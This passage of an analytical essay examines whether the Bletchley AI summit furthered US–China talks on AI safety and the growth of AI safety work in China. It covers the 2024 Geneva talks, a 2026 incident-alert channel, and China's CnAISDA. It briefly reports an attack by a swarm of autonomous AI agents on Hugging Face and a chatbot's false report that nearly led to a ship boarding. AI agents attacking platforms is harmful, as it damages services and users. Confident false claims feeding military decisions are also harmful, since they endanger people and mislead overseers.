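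The article did report real praise, quoting Jourová, the European Commission vice-president, as saying that "for the really big global catastrophic risks, we need to have China on board". This endorses China's presence more directly than her remarks in September did. The article does not mention that Wu had attended on the second day, although MOST had told Reuters so the week before.

The experts' views are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent judgements. On the eve of the summit, Kankan News (2023), a Shanghai broadcaster's site, interviewed Shen Yi and Zhao Chen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It attributed the "small circle" argument to Shen in nearly the same words that Global Times attributed to Qin. It also attributed to Shen and Zhao Chen remarks on Britain's decline after Brexit and China's lead in AI that closely match what Cui had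 told Chen and Zhao in September. The academics may share talking points, or journalists may have reused one another's material. Zhao Chen added a question of his own, whether the second-day group would write rules for everyone or a code of conduct that served its members, and said it needed close watching.

The September warnings were also a poor guide to what Beijing would do. China attended despite the prospect of a restricted role and signed a declaration that Shen had expected to matter little. The warnings may have been bargaining, or the views of academics with no say in the decision.

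It is even harder to tell from the press whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of advanced AI. The Paper reported that Chinese and Western scientists had warned of a threat to human survival. But *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("First AI summit ends: can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?"; Cui and Chen, 2023), in the Chinese edition of Global Times, quoted a law professor on the declaration's concern about control. The professor explained it as a concern about chatbots producing convincing errors, which is a much milder danger than the one the drafters had in mind.

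Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, is a more useful source in the same article. He said the meeting had not been Western-only, but that only the United Nations was suited to truly inclusive AI governance, and he hoped 40 or more countries would come the following year. His preference for the UN matches the initiative, so it probably reflects Chinese policy as well as his own opinion. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also attended, concluded that China's participation and signature showed an "appetite" to engage globally on AI. This is a modest claim based on China's actions at Bletchley rather than its newspapers' coverage.

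## Whether Bletchley advanced US–China engagement on AI safety

Bletchley probably did more for the discussion of AI safety inside China than for contact between Chinese and American officials. The two governments have held official talks on AI since the summit, but their leaders arranged those talks directly, and the main reports on the 2026 round do not credit Bletchley. The evidence of an effect inside China is better, as researchers have linked the summit to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that Chinese experts launched in February 2025. They meant it as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study or test for risks from advanced AI.

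### Talks between the two governments

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, lists the delegations. The US sent officials from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, which also included Wu's ministry (MOST), the economic planning agency, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission.

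The two governments issued separate statements afterwards. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no publicly known second round of talks before Biden left office.

Bletchley may have helped bring about the Geneva talks. Both governments had just endorsed a text on AI risks there, which made talks safer for the leaders to announce. But the Woodside meeting was the leaders' first in a year, and they used it to restart contacts in several areas, including between their armed forces. AI had also become so prominent in 2023 that officials would probably have put it on the agenda anyway, so the order of events alone doesn't show whether Bletchley contributed to the talks.

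Biden and Xi went further on one narrow point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bletchley deserves little credit for this, because the summit dealt with frontier models rather than military AI, and the US had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022. Wu's similar-sounding remark about human control concerned AI systems in general, not the decision to launch a nuclear strike.

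The dialogue resumed under Donald Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. According to Sheehan, the two sides then announced that they would start government talks on AI. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

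Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. On 25 September, as Xi's state visit to Washington ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Official texts soon made that judgement out of date. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it.

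It is unclear how much of this exists in practice. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The next round of talks was due that month. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety when he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a round of talks, so the round may not have taken place.

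China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, the channel that Bessent and Vice Premier He use for tariffs. It was not the first overall, since the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) included this distinction in the article but not in the headline. Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) omitted it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) more accurately called the talks agreed in May "renewed".

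Lim and Kok, EconoTimes, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which reports the September agreement, all cover the 2026 talks in detail without mentioning Bletchley. Sheehan mentions the summit only to illustrate which Chinese ministry handles what. These omissions are weak evidence against Bletchley's influence, because daily journalism seldom looks back three years, and Lim and Kok also leave out the Geneva talks, a much more obvious precedent.

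### What else could explain the 2026 agreement

The two governments had more immediate reasons to talk. Lim and Kok point to the July attack by a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards grew more urgent after such incidents. The AI channel was also part of a larger package the leaders took up during the state visit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

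Wang Zhiyuan (2026) offers a more dramatic explanation in *中美AI具体谈了什么?* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Citing CNN, Wang recounts that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst spotted the error. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent met Vice Premier He. Wang infers a connection but notes that neither government has drawn one.

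The leaders had already discussed the dialogue in May, so the CNN story cannot have started it. The incident itself may have made American officials want an alert system. It is a weaker explanation for why Beijing agreed, since China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

The talks give some support to Trager's view that the two countries can separate shared risks from their rivalry. American officials kept chip export controls out of the September meeting, according to Stanciuc. China took part even though, less than two weeks earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the outputs of American models on a large scale. But Drexel's point that the controls matter more than any joint statement has also held up. Roytburg reports that loosening them was among Xi's main requests in September, and the dispute was still unresolved two months later (Ng,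 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Several analysts doubt that the channel will achieve much. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but that "little will change" in the competition itself. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for reporting, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sheehan favours the talks but expects the most important safety measures to be those each country takes at home.

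Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Much the same was true of the Bletchley Declaration, but an alert system cannot work without named contacts and agreed procedures, so outsiders will eventually be able to tell whether the governments were serious.

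### AI safety inside China

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest case for Bletchley's influence. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents, and concludes that Bletchley and other international forums and statements that included prominent Chinese figures had made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though one that ranked below economic growth.

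In their account, Britain and the US announced AI safety institutes at the summit, and some leading Chinese experts then began to want one too. In June 2024, at the Beijing conference where Wu had given the keynote a year earlier, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, until CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

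Chinese concern about AI safety predates Bletchley. Singer and colleagues date Chinese technical experts' worries about catastrophic risk to the late 2010s. MOST published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Wu's remark on human control at Bletchley therefore reflected a policy that was at least two years old. Xi used almost the same words in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Roytburg interpreted the Washington remark as echoing speeches at the UN Security Council the day before, but the Chinese policy is a more likely source.

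The paper is also less clear about the value of inviting China than about the value of the summit, because it does not separate the effect of attending from the effect of the announcements about the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues write that attending exposed Chinese scientists and policymakers to governments that took testing and international coordination seriously. This is plausible, and their own government's participation may have mattered to officials. But Chinese experts could have read about the institutes, and wanted their own, even if Wu had stayed in Beijing.

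The international scientific report led by Bengio is a more direct result of Bletchley than CnAISDA is, because China backed the report at the summit. Two Chinese scientists then advised on it, Yi Zeng as a member of the expert advisory panel and Zhang Ya-Qin as a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The work has connected Chinese scientists with foreign researchers, which is useful but is not engagement between the Chinese and US governments.

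Sheehan gives a different reason for CnAISDA. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and China did not want to be left out. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need an institute even to be considered. Experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. Bletchley is still relevant because the network grew out of the institutes announced there, but Sheehan's account suggests that the government acted partly to gain admission to the network.

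Singer and colleagues similarly caution that the government's backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", even though the experts who lead it seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Sheehan commented on drafts of the Carnegie paper and has written with Singer.

In mid-2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its Chinese name reverses the order, putting "development" before "safety". Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with it, partly because the US had put one of CnAISDA's member institutions on a trade blacklist.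 The 2026 dialogue went through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng instead.

Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, was more enthusiastic about the summit eight months before the Carnegie paper. He called its results "powerful" and thought Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. He wrote that China's leaders "now repeatedly praise Bletchley's positive role", but added that "it's not just Bletchley", pointing to the Third Plenum decision and to warnings about loss of control from Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

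Singer was urging the British foreign secretary to raise AI safety on a visit to Beijing, so he had reason to stress what Britain had already achieved. The Chinese government valued the recognition, so its official praise is also unsurprising. The idea of Britain as a bridge between the US and China looks weaker now. The two countries had already met in Geneva without British mediation when Singer wrote, and they reached the 2026 agreement through their own leaders and economic officials.

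Advances in AI have since given Chinese leaders their own reasons to worry. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model in January 2025, and Singer and colleagues argue that risks from Chinese models may worry Beijing more than risks from foreign models that most citizens cannot use. In April the Party's Politburo held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Later that year, according to Sheehan, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published a framework that covers loss of human control and now guides new technical standards. Bletchley may have made such work easier to propose, but it explains less of that work as China's own models improve.

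### Seoul, San Francisco and Paris

The summit series that began at Bletchley did not keep China and the US in agreement for long. China sent representatives to the ministerial meeting in Seoul in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, but did not sign the ministers' statement. It also had no part in the separate declaration by ten countries and the EU. China's willingness to talk to Washington therefore did not lead it to endorse the summit's texts, and its absence from them weakens Donelan's claim that China had agreed to keep collaborating in the long term.

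Chinese companies were more forthcoming. Zhipu AI signed the voluntary commitments that developers made at Seoul to set risk thresholds for their models, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed at Paris, according to Singer and colleagues. In December 2024, between those two summits, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry released a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This is good evidence that ideas from the summits reached Chinese industry, though the domestic version was based on the commitments made at Seoul rather than on Bletchley.

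China was absent when the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It had no national institute to send, and the US, as host, had not included it. The meeting opened four days after Biden and Xi issued their nuclear statement in Lima. The US could evidently reach an understanding with China at the leaders' level while keeping it out of technical work on testing, much as Britain had done on the second day at Bletchley.

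At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

China also sent a far more senior delegate to Paris. Zhang Guoqing is a vice premier and Politburo member, whereas Wu was a vice minister. Sheehan suggests this may reflect both stronger Chinese engagement and the Paris summit's different emphasis. He adds that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, while France had invited them early and at leader level. Wu's rank may therefore reflect Beijing's view of the invitation more than its interest in AI safety. Zhang's rank is no better a measure of that interest, because the Paris summit had moved away from safety. Vice Premier He probably had a role in the 2026 talks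 simply because he was already Bessent's counterpart on trade.
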